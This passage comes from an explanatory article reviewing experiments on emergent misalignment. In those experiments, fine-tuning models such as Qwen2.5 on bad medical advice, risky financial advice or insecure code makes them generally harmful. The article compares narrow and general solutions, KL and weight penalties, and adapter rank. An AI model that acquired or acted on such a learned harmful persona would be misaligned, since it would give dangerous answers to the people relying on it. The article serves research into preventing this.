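where L_medical is the loss on the bad medical answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the *KL divergence* between the original chat model and the fine-tuned one on the other fields. It is zero when both models give every next word the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The best narrow steering vector (a kind of fine-tuning explained below) needed a β of a million.

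| Training data and objective | Bad advice on medical questions | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 bad medical answers | about 60% | about 40% |
| bad medical answers diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| bad medical answers with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a smaller β, some models seemed narrow but became generally harmful when the group scaled up their fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show before the scaling.

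Diluting the bad advice with good advice from other fields did not work as well as the KL penalty. Even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, the model became generally harmful, although being harmful in every field would not fit the good advice. This is hard to explain as a choice between two solutions that both fit the data perfectly. The model may have fitted some of the good answers poorly, or learned to be harmful except in the fields where it saw good advice.

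Training on very small datasets also produced narrow models. About four examples, repeated many times, were enough to produce one with the smallest adapter, though these models gave bad medical advice much less often. Small datasets also favoured memorisation in modular arithmetic, but it isn't known whether the weight norm explains both cases.

### Loss at a given norm

The group compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The layer count matches that of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights.

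- A *steering vector* adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, whatever the question.
- A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a product AB of two thin matrices. At rank 1, it reads a single direction of the internal state and writes a single direction.
- At rank 32, the adapter can read and write 32 directions.

The researchers multiplied each trained solution by a range of factors and measured its loss on the bad medical advice at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the general solution to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution was therefore more efficient, much as the general rule was in Varma and colleagues' account of modular arithmetic.

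Rescaling changes the length of a solution but not its direction, and a narrow solution in some other direction might need a smaller norm. The test therefore gives only an upper limit on the norm that a narrow solution needs. The difference in loss is also less surprising than it looks because, as one reader of the post pointed out, adding a second term to the objective should make the fit to the medical data worse. The norm is better evidence because the KL penalty doesn't act on it directly.

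The general solution may need smaller weights because the model already responds strongly to its direction. It changed the model's outputs about twice as much as the narrow solution, measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution affected predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one at the same norm. The background in the bird example needed less weight for a similar reason.

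### Noise and reversion

To test stability, the group replaced a trained set of parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same and only the direction changes. As ε grew, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster than that of the general one in all three kinds of fine-tuning.

Nadaf measured the curvature of the loss around the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, along eight weight directions taken from models fine-tuned on bad advice. The total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions, so the loss is not flat along the harmful directions. This is compatible with the result of the noise test, because Nadaf moved the original model along the harmful directions, while the noise test moved a fine-tuned solution away from its own direction. Steep curvature also fits the idea that small changes along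 these directions have large effects.

In a further test, the group took narrow models, removed the KL penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters became generally harmful again. The general solution's lower loss on the medical data is enough to explain this without weight decay. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, decay can move a network between two solutions that both fit the training data almost perfectly.

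In slides about the study, Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that they haven't validated them for prediction. They also hypothesize about pretraining but ran no pretraining experiments.

### A condition that misfires

The general solution may have lower loss for a reason other than the weight norm. A commenter on the post asked why a model that is harmful everywhere should be better at giving bad medical advice than a model that is harmful only there. Turner, one of the post's two first authors, suggested that the narrow model has to check internally whether a question is medical, and that the loss is very high when this check fails.

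Suppose the general model gives each word of a bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per word. Suppose a narrow model gives each word 0.55 on 98% of questions, but only 0.001 on the 2% where its check fails. The narrow model's average loss is 0.72, which is higher than the general model's even though it does better on almost every question.

Another reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Someone replied that confidence matters more than outright mistakes. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. A narrow model that is 95% sure the question is medical must still assign some probability to a good answer, while the general model can assign all of it to a bad one.

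That kind of hedging adds little to the loss by itself. A model that split its probability between two complete answers this way would add at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to its loss on the whole answer. The explanation therefore works only if many questions are doubtful or the model keeps hedging at every word. If the reply is right, the model's confidence in bad advice should fall as questions seem less medical, which can be tested. The explanation is also compatible with the norm result, because the model would need to use some of its weights to detect medical questions.

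### Later tests of the general solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. They were looking for a training run that would fit this narrow data well without general harm. None of the schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. This supports the claim that the narrow solution is hard to find, at least for this model and dataset.

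Fine-tuning on insecure code gave different results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained rank-32 adapters for 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared late in the models that showed it. At the last checkpoint with no significant difference from the secure-code copy, they had learned 93% of the coding task on average.

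A simple account based on norm does not easily explain these early checkpoints. The adapters had probably moved less by then than at the end of training, yet the models had learned the narrow task without measurable general harm. If small updates favoured the general solution, the harm should appear at least as early as the skill. However, Schreiber and Goldstein did not compare norms, and a difference in harm too small to be significant does not prove that the models had learned a narrow solution. In their medical experiments, the narrow skill and the general harm were harder to separate.

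The type of data may explain much of the disagreement. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on advice datasets instead of code produced misalignment rates of up to 9% even in a Llama model with a billion weights. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

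Li and colleagues also found that the general solution does not generalize equally to all questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question lay from the average training question in the model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

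Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets learn nearly the same harmful direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. In one Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. A norm measured on medical data may therefore be a poor guide to the norm for code.

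It may also be hard to remove the general solution without losing the narrow skill. Nadaf blocked a small set of directions in the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning. Before any harmful training, these directions already distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking them reduced general misalignment from 27.7% to zero but also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach.

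### Penalties on weights and on behaviour

None of these experiments varies weight decay. On an adapter, decay shrinks the matrices A and B, which pulls the model back towards its original weights. If the general solution needs a smaller norm, stronger decay should favour it and so make the unwanted behaviour more likely, as it did with large shortcuts in some of the linear problems.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the closest test in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and added the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the list of starting weights.

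| λ | Harmful answers to general questions | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

The penalty removed the coding behaviour and left general harm close to zero. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that limiting the size of the update isn't enough to produce emergent misalignment from this dataset. Harmful answers in the first column rose from one to nine out of 800. Only coherent answers can count as harmful, so greater coherence explains part of the rise. With a single run per setting and no secure-code controls, the rest could be a small real effect or noise.

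This experiment can't show whether a penalty would preserve or remove general harm, because there was almost none to begin with. Bad medical advice would have been a better test, since full fine-tuning on it produced harmful answers about 22% of the time.

Limiting the adapter's rank had a larger effect than limiting the size of the update. On insecure code, the rate of harmful answers to general questions fell steadily as the rank rose:

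| Adapter rank | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing harmful direction instead. They tested this by moving the model's internal state along that direction before fine-tuning. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code. The higher-rank adapters also reached lower training losses, so it's hard to separate the effect of rank from that of training progress. The fine-tuning method mattered much less with bad medical advice, where rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning both produced general harm in more than a fifth of answers.

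Other work penalises changes in behaviour or internal features instead of weights. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty removed about 95% of general misalignment. The same penalty prevented models from learning the harder versions of a harmless task that conflicted with their usual behaviour. The paper's L2 penalty applies to distances between internal features, so it doesn't test the weight norm either.

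A search found no study that varies weight decay in fine-tuning on bad advice. At the usual strengths, weight decay might have little effect in such a study. Drake and Eberstadt's main adapter runs used no weight decay, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 750 steps. With that learning rate and number of steps, AdamW with λ = 0.01 would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.01%. Halving the weight would require a λ of about 90.
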